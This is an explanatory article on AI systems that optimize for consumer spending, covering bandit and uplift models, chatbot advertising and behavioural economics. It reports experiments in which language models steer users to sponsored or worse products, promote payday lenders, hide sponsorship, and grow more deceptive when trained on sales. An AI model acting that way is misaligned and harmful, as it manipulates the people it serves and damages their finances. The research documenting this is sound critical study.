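# When AI systems that persuade people to spend become manipulative: consumer finances, behavioural evidence and the legal tests of unfairness

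## What does it mean to optimize an AI system for spending?

Companies that sell online use software to decide which product each customer sees first, when to send a message, how large a discount to offer and, increasingly, what words to use. A *spending optimizer* is an AI system that makes such choices to increase sales, borrowing or betting. Shops, lenders and bookmakers use these systems, and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, joined them in 2026 when it began to sell advertising.

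Much of this is ordinary selling, and some of it helps buyers. A person who wants running shoes is better off hearing that they are on sale. The selling becomes troubling if the software finds that people buy, borrow or bet more when they are short of money, tired or struggling to stop, and times its offers to those moments. Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom already contains tests for unfair selling. Whether those tests cover such cases depends a good deal on how the software chooses its offers.

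### Prediction, selection and the pitch

A spending optimizer uses a model to predict how a given person will respond to a given offer. The model takes the data the company holds about the person (past purchases, time since the last visit, perhaps the text of a conversation) and a possible action, such as a 10% discount at 8 p.m., and outputs *p(x, a)*, the probability that a person with characteristics *x* buys after action *a*. If a sale then brings a profit of *m(a)* and the action costs *c(a)*, the simplest optimizer chooses the action that maximizes *m(a)·p(x, a) − c(a)*.

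Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the company has to find it by trial. One common method is a *bandit* algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine because a gambler facing a row of machines must decide how long to test each one before settling on the best. The algorithm sends variants of an offer to different customers, counts the sales and gradually shifts customers to the leading variant. It keeps sending the others to a small share of customers in case the early counts were luck. A *contextual* bandit also takes account of who the customer is, so one person may get messages in the morning and another at midnight.

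An *uplift model* predicts something slightly different, namely how much the offer changes the chance of a purchase:

*uplift = P(buy, given the offer) − P(buy, given no offer)*

Suppose a message raises one customer's chance of buying from 40% to 41% and another's from 2% to 8%. A model that ranks customers only by how likely they are to buy would put the first customer higher. An uplift model ranks the second higher, because the message adds six percentage points to that customer's chance of buying and only one to the first's. Companies estimate these differences by withholding the message from a random group.

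Uplift measures how much a message changes people's behaviour, but not why. Those six points could come from people who had not heard about the discount or from people who had resolved to stop shopping and gave in at eleven at night, and the sales data would look the same in both cases.

Until recently people wrote the variants, which limited their number. A language model can write hundreds, and in a conversation it can respond to the doubt a customer has just raised. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors.

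### The objective and the feedback signal

A system's *objective* is the quantity it is built to raise, and its *feedback signal* is the recorded event that shows whether that quantity has risen. OpenAI's instructions to advertisers describe both in unusual detail.

OpenAI's help page *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that an advertiser first picks one "conversion event", such as a purchase or a sign-up, and cannot change it once the campaign exists. The advertiser also sets the most it would bid for one such event. The system then predicts how likely a conversion is and calculates a bid from that. In the simplest version, an advertiser willing to pay $100 for a purchase would bid $3 for a click with a 3% chance of leading to one, and $1 for a click with a 1% chance. The bids enter an auction that OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes as relevance-weighted and second-price, in which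 the winner pays roughly what it took to beat the runner-up. When someone buys, the merchant's website or server reports the purchase to OpenAI. The company wrote in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that such reports help it match ads to people and build systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone".

These outcomes are the advertiser's. OpenAI's developer guide to the same campaigns says that ad delivery depends on the chosen event and on ad quality, relevance, click likelihood and conversion likelihood. OpenAI also states that the auction aims at value for users as well as advertisers, and it withholds ads from accounts it identifies as under-18s'. But none of the listed factors concerns how a purchase affects the buyer's finances. Such a factor would be hard to add, because the merchant who reports the sale doesn't know whether the buyer can afford it.

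Harm also tends to be left out of what these systems optimize for because of a statistical problem. OpenAI advises advertisers to choose an event "with enough signal", because rare events make a campaign hard to evaluate. The advice is sound for anyone training such a system, but serious financial harm is rare and appears late. A sale is recorded within minutes, while a missed loan payment may appear months later in another company's records. By then the attribution window, the period within which a platform credits a sale to an ad, has usually closed.

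### An invented example: three times to send an offer

A hypothetical retailer can send the same honest discount at one of three times: Monday lunchtime, Saturday morning, or late at night a few days before payday. The numbers below are made up. The overdraft rate is the share of buyers who go overdrawn in the week after they buy.

| Time of message | Purchase rate | Overdraft rate among buyers | Purchases per 100,000 messages | Overdrafts per 100,000 messages |
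|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday lunchtime | 2.0% | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Saturday morning | 2.4% | 1% | 2,400 | 24 |
| Late night before payday | 3.1% | 6% | 3,100 | 186 |

A bandit algorithm that optimizes for purchases quickly settles on the late-night message. After about 4,400 messages at each time, the gap between the purchase rates of 2.4% and 3.1% is already twice its standard error, and a large retailer can send that many in one batch. By then roughly eight of the late-night buyers have gone overdrawn, compared with one of the Saturday buyers, but the retailer does not record overdrafts, so they have no effect on which message the algorithm selects.

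The marketer wrote a truthful offer, and the engineer set the software to increase sales. No one at the company intended the harm or chose to target people who were running out of money. The software's only variables are the hour of the day and a count of sales, so it has no measure of how much money people have left.

The table does not prove that the late message caused the extra overdrafts. People who shop at that hour may be poorer, and some would have gone overdrawn anyway. To find out, the retailer would have to assign the three sending times at random, collect overdraft data on everyone who received a message, whether or not they bought, and compare the groups.

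Adding overdrafts to the objective doesn't settle the matter either. Moving the message from Saturday to late night gains 700 sales and adds 162 overdrafts, or about 4.3 extra sales for each extra overdraft. At $10 profit a sale, the late message still scores higher unless the retailer sets the penalty for each overdraft above about $43. Someone has to choose that penalty, and a company that sets it too low will get the same result as before, with a clearer record that it knew about the overdrafts.

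### Financial wellbeing, and why satisfaction is something else

An overdraft is one symptom of poor *financial wellbeing*. The concept comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer finance, whose researchers began by asking people across the country what the phrase meant to them. The CFPB's *Measuring financial well-being* groups the answers under security and freedom of choice, each in the present and the future. Security means being able to pay bills and control day-to-day finances now, and having a cushion against the unexpected later. Freedom of choice means being able to afford things like a meal out or a holiday now, and being on course for future goals such as paying off a student loan.

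Under this definition, spending on pleasure is part of financial wellbeing, so a system does not harm people merely by getting them to spend more.

The CFPB measures financial well-being with ten questions. Six ask how well a statement describes the person ("I could handle a major unexpected expense"), and four ask how often a statement applies ("I have money left over at the end of the month"). Each answer earns 0 to 4 points. A table converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, adjusted for age and whether someone else read the questions aloud. The CFPB tested the questions on more than 15,000 people and found that the results correlate strongly with credit scores and experience of material hardship.

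The scale is a survey of how people see their own financial position, and the CFPB warns that it does not replace direct measures such as debt. There is no cut-off for a good score, and small changes may be measurement error. A single bad purchase would seldom change the score noticeably. A company optimizing for spending could use the scale to check on groups of customers occasionally, but it is far too slow and coarse to guide each message. Overdrafts, missed payments and repeat borrowing are cruder measures of financial well-being, but a company could count them every week.

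Companies more often measure whether customers are satisfied than whether spending has harmed their finances. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot, and were then offered $1 to give it up. Those who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly. The share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7%, with no significant difference between the groups, even though some of the chatbots had been pushing sponsored titles. Both measures are reasonable ways to find out whether people like what they chose, but neither can detect financial harm, since a person can be delighted with a new phone and miss the rent because they bought it. The experiment was especially unlikely to reveal such harm because the e-book was free.

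### Where these systems stood in late 2026

Advertising inside chatbots grew quickly. OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that by 21 October, just over eight months after launch, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, although those on several paid plans see no ads. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and most campaigns by then used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI says that ads are labelled, are kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them.

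Checkout inside the chat has been slower to catch on. OpenAI launched a version for US shoppers in September 2025 but retreated in March 2026, letting merchants use their own checkouts instead. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks, in *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), put the share of shoppers who completed a purchase through the buy button below 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%. Google has continued with its own version. PYMNTS's *Google Launches Agentic Commerce With Etsy and Wayfair* (2026) reports that US users have been able to buy from Etsy and Wayfair inside Google's Gemini assistant and AI search since February. Canadian users gained a similar service on 4 November, which uses payment and delivery details already saved in Google Wallet. Quintet's *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (2026) notes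 that Google presents the service to retailers as a way to reduce abandoned carts, though shoppers sometimes abandon a cart because they have reconsidered the purchase.

Retailers have their own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky, and so do banks. Bank of America's Erica had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, according to bank figures cited in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Erica gives predefined responses and does not run on a language model. In a survey of 836 UK retail investors cited in the same paper, 54% had already used AI to get information about investments.

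These facts show that companies use the parts described above at a very large scale, but they don't show that any particular company's system exploits people's weaknesses.

### Five example systems

The difference between persuasion and manipulation gives a rough first way to sort good uses from bad. *Persuasion* gives a person reasons, accurate information or an honest appeal to feeling, and leaves the person to judge. *Manipulation* bypasses that judgement, for instance by hiding what is going on or exploiting a known weakness. Philosophers and economists disagree about exactly where the line falls, and plenty of advertising is close to it.

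Five invented systems, A to E, put the contrast to work.

| System | What counts as success | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A: a reminder of a discount on an item the person searched for | A purchase | Whether the person can afford it |
| B: a shopping assistant that talks people into a dearer sponsored item | A sale of the sponsored item | Whether the cheaper item would have done as well |
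| C: a lending app that offers a loan when it predicts the account will run short | A loan taken | Whether repayment leaves the borrower short again |
| D: a betting app that sends a bonus when it predicts the customer will stop | Another bet | Whether the customer was trying to stop |
| E: a subscription whose cancellation steps were tuned to make people give up | A subscription that continues | Whether the subscriber wanted to leave |

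A looks legitimate because the person has already shown an interest, the message is true and useful, and they can ignore it without penalty. But the late-night discount in the overdraft example was also true and easy to ignore, so whether A is legitimate still depends on how the company tunes it. E looks plainly wrong. Its cancellation steps offer no reason to stay, and they keep a customer only when someone who has decided to leave fails to cancel.

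The other three are hard because each has an honest version that uses the same prediction. In B, the more expensive item may really be better, and the assistant may give good reasons for it, but the shopper probably thinks the assistant is advising them when it is selling to them. In C, a forecast that an account will run short is also a forecast that its owner needs money. The loan might prevent a bounced rent payment, or it might reach the borrower when they are least able to shop around. D depends on why the customer was about to stop. A customer who was just bored gets a small gift, but one who had resolved to quit gets a reason to put it off, and the app records the next bet the same way in both cases.

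## How strongly can AI systems steer what people buy?

System B, the shopping assistant that tries to persuade people to buy a more expensive sponsored item, is a concern only if it succeeds. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether such persuasion works by choosing which product a chatbot promotes and counting which products people pick.

In the simplest experimental design, an AI steers people towards one of two products. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopping assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant, which was forbidden to lie, asked people about their preferences and then nudged them towards one of the products. Reversing the direction of the nudge would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The nudge worked less strongly on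 people who noticed it than on the 39% who did not, but it worked on both groups. The purchases were hypothetical, and people may be easier to sway when they aren't really buying anything.

### The e-book experiments

Salvi and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembled a real shop. Participants, who were regular e-book readers living in the US, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40 and picked one to receive. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average they were neither better nor worse than the rest. Someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

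One group used a search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
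| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The rate was 22.4% with the search page and 26.8% with the chatbot, a gap within the range of chance. The rate more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade, and all five were about equally persuasive.

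The transcripts suggest how the chatbots steered shoppers. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one and almost always praised the sponsored book in superlatives. They also played down the other books, either by adding caveats or by describing them in a flat sentence or two. Shoppers chose sponsored books most often in the conversations where the chatbot did this most. That is only a correlation, since the chatbots' tactics varied as each conversation went on, and they may have used more of them on shoppers who were already wavering. The chatbots rarely made things up, so a ban on false claims would have left most of the persuasion intact.

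### What these measures can reveal about harm

Choosing a sponsored book is not a harm. A reader whom the chatbot steered to one lost only the difference in value between that book and the one they would have picked, which may have been nothing.

Persuaded participants turned down the $1 offered for their book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction, and they may be right. But the offer came minutes after a chatbot had praised the book and before anyone had read a page, so it measured the expectations the chatbot had just raised. Most participants also had very little at stake, since roughly two-thirds took the dollar.

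The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and made the offer again. In the persuasion groups, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. This drop is the experiment's closest measure of regret, although some people may simply have disliked learning that a chatbot had tried to influence them. The share fell by just as much in the group that had seen warnings and labels throughout, which suggests that the researchers' explanation of the manipulation mattered more to people than the sponsorship itself.

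### Why "Sponsored" labels did so little

Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. In Werner and colleagues' study, 61% noticed the bias, perhaps because it is easier to see when there are only two products.

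Labels and a warning raised detection to 35.1% but lowered sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margins of error, they might have cut the rate by as much as 12 points, but even then nearly half of the participants would have picked a sponsored book.

Shoppers can skip a search result labelled as sponsored. In a conversation, however, the same chatbot describes every product, and a label on one book doesn't alert the shopper to the caveats attached to the others. The chatbots used nearly identical tactics whether or not sponsored products were labelled, and some presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

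Hiding the intent to persuade lowered the sponsored share to 40.7%, still about twice the chance rate. Hardly anyone could identify the books the chatbot had promoted.

### Paying more, and getting less

Nobody in these experiments spent their own money. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal studied spending directly by giving each of 265 people in a laboratory €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some searched in the usual way. Others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget. This last version urged one shopper to "invest just a bit more" in a black T-shirt.

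People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, and the increase was largest with the steering version, at over one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. The items they bought had no better user ratings. But a T-shirt might last longer or fit better without earning a higher rating, so the evidence that people paid more is stronger than the evidence that they got nothing for it. Chatbot users spent more even though they reported less trust than searchers and found the task harder. Zac and Gal attribute part of the increase to the fact that Amazon's search favours best sellers while chatbots favour well-known brands, which tend to cost more. Chatbots could therefore raise spending even when nobody has told them to.

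With clothes and novels, a seller can always reply that the customer liked the dearer one. Greubel and colleagues designed a choice in which one option was worse for everybody. Participants first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers of funds that tracked the same invented index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units and 3%. An investor who paid in *x* units each time ended up with

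*(x − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index*

The growth term is the same for both providers, so market growth doesn't affect which is better. For someone paying in 45 units, A leaves 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 before growth, and B leaves 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone paying in 100, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. The two are equal at about 66.7 units, with A better below that amount and B better above it.

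Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini raised this to 87.2% when instructed to promote the better provider and cut it to 34.4% when instructed to promote the worse one. In a separate check with neutral instructions, the model identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 cases, so it was not promoting the worse one because it had misread the fees. Human advisers with no financial training, who were paid a £2.50 commission for steering an investor successfully, had less effect than the chatbot. The share choosing the better provider was 80.1% when they promoted it and 48.8% when they promoted the worse one. A smaller group of professional advisers had more effect than the untrained advisers but still less than the chatbot.

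Disclosure didn't reduce the chatbot's influence here either. Investors who learned that it came from their "bank", another participant who stood to earn a bonus from their choice, followed its advice just as readily. This warning was weaker than the labels on the e-books, however, because investors knew that a bonus existed but not which provider would trigger it. They therefore couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased.

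The loss in this experiment is unambiguous but small, at about 3% of the fund's value for the investor paying in 45 units and about 2% for the one paying in 100. Real funds charge fees every year, and over thirty years a small difference in annual fees can take a substantial part of someone's savings.

### How readily language models take the sponsor's side

A company might give its assistant only a hint rather than an explicit instruction to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with no human buyers. The instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price.

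Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Every model had the same instructions, so a company's choice of model affects how hard its assistant sells, even if the company did not consider this when choosing. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

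The models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who appeared well off and 48.6% of those who appeared poor. This gap may reflect concern for users' budgets, but it could also reflect a judgement about who is likely to buy. Wu and colleagues also tested cases where the user could not afford the expensive flight. The models still recommended it 21.4% of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, and 31.5% of the time when the user could afford neither. If the models were protecting users' finances, they should have recommended it less often in the second case.

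In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models mentioned the sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those replies. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves. Telling a model to serve only the customer often helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often in over 90% of cases.

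The most serious result concerns high-cost credit, meaning small, short-term loans at very high interest rates. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders where necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models shown promoted them in at least 60% of replies. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so refusing was technically possible.

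*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them with openly published weights. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and promoted payday lending in 958 of 1,000 replies. Two older OpenAI models promoted it in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted these promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". This method would also count warnings against payday loans, though a hand check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare. The flight percentages are less reliable because they depend on which language model classifies the replies. The share of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifier.

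Maier and colleagues also tested requests that shoppers could make to avoid being steered. Asking the assistant to put every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one cut sponsored recommendations on the open models to 1.0%, while asking it to act as an independent adviser left the rate at 20.1%. Much of the first request's effect presumably comes from its second half, where the shopper has already decided to choose on price. A comparison table is also little use to someone who needs cash today and is referred to a payday lender.

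### From one purchase to a household's finances

The goods in the experiments with human buyers were cheap: a novel, a T-shirt, an investment worth a few pounds. People take more care over a car than over a paperback, so steering may weaken as prices rise. But expensive purchases such as loans and insurance are often harder to judge, and the fund experiment suggests that people rely on a chatbot when they can't easily do the calculations themselves. The existing results don't show which effect is stronger.

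Each experiment also covered only one session. Over months, shoppers might come to trust an assistant more, or they might notice it steering them and stop listening. None of the researchers recorded savings, debts or overdrafts. Someone who spends an extra euro on a T-shirt may spend a euro less on lunch, so multiplying the extra euro by a year's purchases would not measure the loss of financial wellbeing.

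Sales figures suggest that the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s influence on ecommerce sales is minimal* describes a working paper by researchers in Hamburg and Frankfurt, who found ChatGPT less effective at turning shoppers into buyers than almost every traditional channel except paid social media. But people use ChatGPT mostly to gather information, so the finding doesn't measure how well a chatbot sells once a company has set it to promote particular products.

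A spending optimizer also differs from the chatbots in these experiments because it can learn to steer people from its sales record, without being instructed to. The researchers who steered people wrote that goal into the chatbot's instructions, where an auditor could read it.

### What training on sales does to honesty

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built a small version of that learning process. A language model read the description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each played by another language model with its own persona, commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the seller model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the seller throughout to stay truthful.

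The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and compared each with its original version on new products. A separate model checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model | Trained on | Win rate against untrained version | Misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
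| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The "increase in sales" means that Llama's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above an even 50%. The 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. A company that sends millions of messages would still send thousands more misleading pitches at that rate.

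Qwen's misrepresentation rose by around half while its sales hardly moved, which complicates the idea that a model gains sales by being less honest. In a pitch for a watch case, for example, the trained model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. The check covered only misrepresentation of this kind, so a truthful pitch that put unfair pressure on a customer would have passed.

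Simulated customers may not resemble real ones, so El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to people, who preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) has since reported a randomized field trial of a sales agent trained on commercial conversations.

Later experiments give conflicting results on how reliably training for profit produces deception. In *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), language models haggled with each other when one side knew more than the other. Training them to maximize their own payoff made them more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and the training method penalized drifting far from the original model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in deception after training models towards a business's interests. But the untrained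 model there already deceived in 51% of cases when it had a business incentive, and one form of training for honesty reduced this only to 40%.

A seller can also learn to take more of the customer's money without lying. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a mid-sized model as a seller using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. After training, the seller captured 59% of the available gains from trade, up from 31%, while the share of items sold fell from 89.5% to 80.6%. Checking for false claims would not detect that the seller was making more from fewer deals.

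Software that can't write text can also learn to exploit consumers. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a marketplace in which an AI agent shops on the consumer's behalf. The agent was a formula with biases, such as favouring products at the top of a list, that Affonso set to match measurements of real language models. The platform learned by trial and error how to rank products, and the sellers learned how to describe them and how much to bid for position. After thousands of rounds, consumers' gains, measured as the quality of what they got minus its price, were 37.1% lower than in a market that ranked products by quality. The platform and the sellers never communicated, and their learning rules contained no description of the agent's biases. When Affonso removed those biases, the harm disappeared.

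## Why do people spend against their own plans, and what can an algorithm do with that?

In Affonso's simulated marketplace, software learned to profit from the biases of an AI shopping agent. When people shop for themselves, a seller can profit in the same way from their *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now relative to anything later. A person with this bias can plan in March to save in April, then want to spend when April comes, and be sincere both times.

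### A purchase that looks good only at the till

Economists usually describe present bias with a formula that David Laibson popularized in 1997. A person at time *t* values a course of action at

*u(t) + β·[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]*

where *u* is the pleasure minus the pain in each period. Delta (δ) is ordinary patience, and it shrinks each further period by the same proportion. Beta (β) applies once, to everything that isn't happening now. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and a lower β means a stronger one.

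Suppose a jacket brings 100 units of pleasure on the day of purchase, and paying for it causes 120 units of pain. The shopper has β = 0.7 and δ = 1.

| When the shopper judges it | When payment is due | Value of buying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | A month after purchase | 0.7 × (100 − 120) = −14 | Plans not to buy |
| At the till | At once | 100 − 120 = −20 | Doesn't buy |
| At the till | A month after purchase | 100 − 0.7 × 120 = +16 | Buys |

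Deferring the payment is enough to change the shopper's decision from no to yes, even though the jacket and its price stay the same. Ordinary impatience would not cause this reversal. With β = 1 and δ = 0.7, the deferred purchase is worth 16 at the till and 70 − 58.8 = 11.2 when judged a month ahead, so an impatient shopper plans to buy the jacket and then does.

With these numbers, anyone whose β is below 100/120, or about 0.83, will buy the jacket if payment is deferred. A retailer can find such people without estimating anyone's β, by using an uplift model to identify the kinds of customer who respond most to the deferral.

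### Foreseeing the problem, or not

Economists call consumers *sophisticated* if they foresee their own present bias and *naive* if they do not. They write β̂ ("beta-hat") for the β that a person expects to have later. A fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive one has β̂ = 1, and many people may be in between.

A month before the shopping trip, a sophisticated shopper with β = 0.7 knows that the deferred payment will be too tempting. That shopper would accept up to 14 units of inconvenience today to prevent the purchase, perhaps by deleting the shop's app. A naive shopper dislikes the idea of the purchase just as much but expects to resist, and so takes no precautions. Partial self-knowledge may not help. For example, a shopper who expects a β of 0.9 predicts that the jacket will be worth 100 − 108 = −8 at the till, so also leaves the app installed.

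The best-known evidence that companies earn money from such mistakes comes from gyms. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over a whole membership they paid roughly $1,400, about $600 more than they needed to.

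These members predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17, an error that someone with accurate self-knowledge would not make. Their choice of a flat fee doesn't by itself prove that they were naive, because a sophisticated person might choose it on purpose to make each visit free and harder to skip. Members on the monthly contract, which renewed until they cancelled, were also slow to leave. On average, more than two full months passed between their last visit and the end of their membership. They were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people on an annual contract that expired automatically, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave every month.

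DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident, either about their future self-control or about how easily they would fit exercise into their lives. They accept that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could also explain most of the findings, and that forgetfulness could explain the slow cancellations. A company that tunes its cancellation steps by experiment, as in system E, earns the same revenue whichever explanation is right.

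### A loan designed around a wrong prediction

A lender can design a contract to exploit a borrower's naivety. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models competing lenders who offer a loan with a choice of repayment plans. At signing, the borrower cares equally about the pain of repaying in month 1 and in month 2, but when month 1 arrives, the borrower multiplies the pain of month 2 by β.

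The following invented figures show how this works. Suppose that β is 0.7 and that repaying *x* dollars causes *x*²/200 units of pain, so each extra dollar hurts more than the last. Lenders can raise money at no interest, and competition drives their profits to zero. The model then gives these contracts:

| | Borrows | Repays in month 1 | Repays in month 2 | Net benefit, judged at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
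| What the naive borrower expects | $243 | $156 | $0 | 121 |
| What the naive borrower does | $243 | $100 | $143 | 91 |
| What the sophisticated borrower expects and does | $200 | $100 | $100 | 100 |

The naive borrower signs because the loan looks very cheap, with only $156 to repay on $243 borrowed. In month 1, repaying the whole $156 would cause 121 units of pain. Paying $100 now and $143 a month later would cause 50 units now and 102 later, but the borrower gives the later pain a weight of only 0.7, so the total also feels like 121. The lender has set the terms so that the two options feel equally bad and a tiny incentive is enough to make the borrower delay. Putting off $56 of repayment then costs the borrower $143 a month later.

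A borrower who expects a β of 0.71 makes the same mistake as one who expects a β of 1. Both overestimate the pain of delay, the first only slightly, and so expect to repay quickly. The paper's central result is that a small error in self-knowledge can cause a large loss, because the lender designs the penalty around that error. Underestimating one's self-control does no harm in the model.

Heidhues and Kőszegi compare these contracts with the credit cards of the time. A card was a bargain for anyone who cleared the balance every month, but carrying over even $1 could bring interest charges on every purchase. They propose banning large penalties for small delays, so that borrowers who slightly mispredict when they will repay would pay only a little more.

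The model leaves out default and assumes that borrowers cannot sign with a second lender, but it does not depend on lenders knowing who is naive. If lenders can't tell, naive and sophisticated borrowers sign the same contract, and the penalties that naive borrowers pay cover the cost of cheap credit for sophisticated ones.

### What a personalized price picks up

An algorithm that can tell customers apart lets a company charge each one a different price. According to Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), the Harvard law professor Oren Bar-Gill divides a customer's willingness to pay into three components: income, interest in the product, and misperceptions and biases. Companies using AI try to set a price just below the total, and they can do so without knowing how much of it comes from misperceptions and biases.

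Present bias can lead people to underestimate the cost of a contract with late fees, because they expect to be more disciplined next month. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) gives the example of a credit card that is worth $60 to a customer and has a $50 annual fee and a $25 charge for each late payment. The customer takes the card expecting never to be late, then pays late twice and pays $100 in total.

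The next table extends the argument to personalized prices, again with invented numbers. The product costs $50 to make. The seller either charges everyone $70 or charges each buyer the most they would pay.

| Buyer | True value | Perceived value | Buyer's gain at $70 | Buyer's gain at a personalized price | Joint gain to buyer and seller if the sale happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, well informed | $100 | $100 | $30 | $0 | $50 |
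| Lukewarm, well informed | $60 | $60 | No purchase | $0 | $10 |
| Badly misinformed | $40 | $100 | −$30 | −$60 | −$10 |
| Slightly misinformed | $40 | $60 | No purchase | −$20 | −$10 |

The badly misinformed buyer pays $100 for something worth $40 and loses $60. The seller makes $50 of that, and the remaining $10 is a loss to society, because the product cost $10 more to make than it was worth to the buyer. At $70, the waste would be the same, but the buyer would lose only $30. The slightly misinformed buyer would not have bought at $70, so the personalized price causes both that buyer's loss and the waste.

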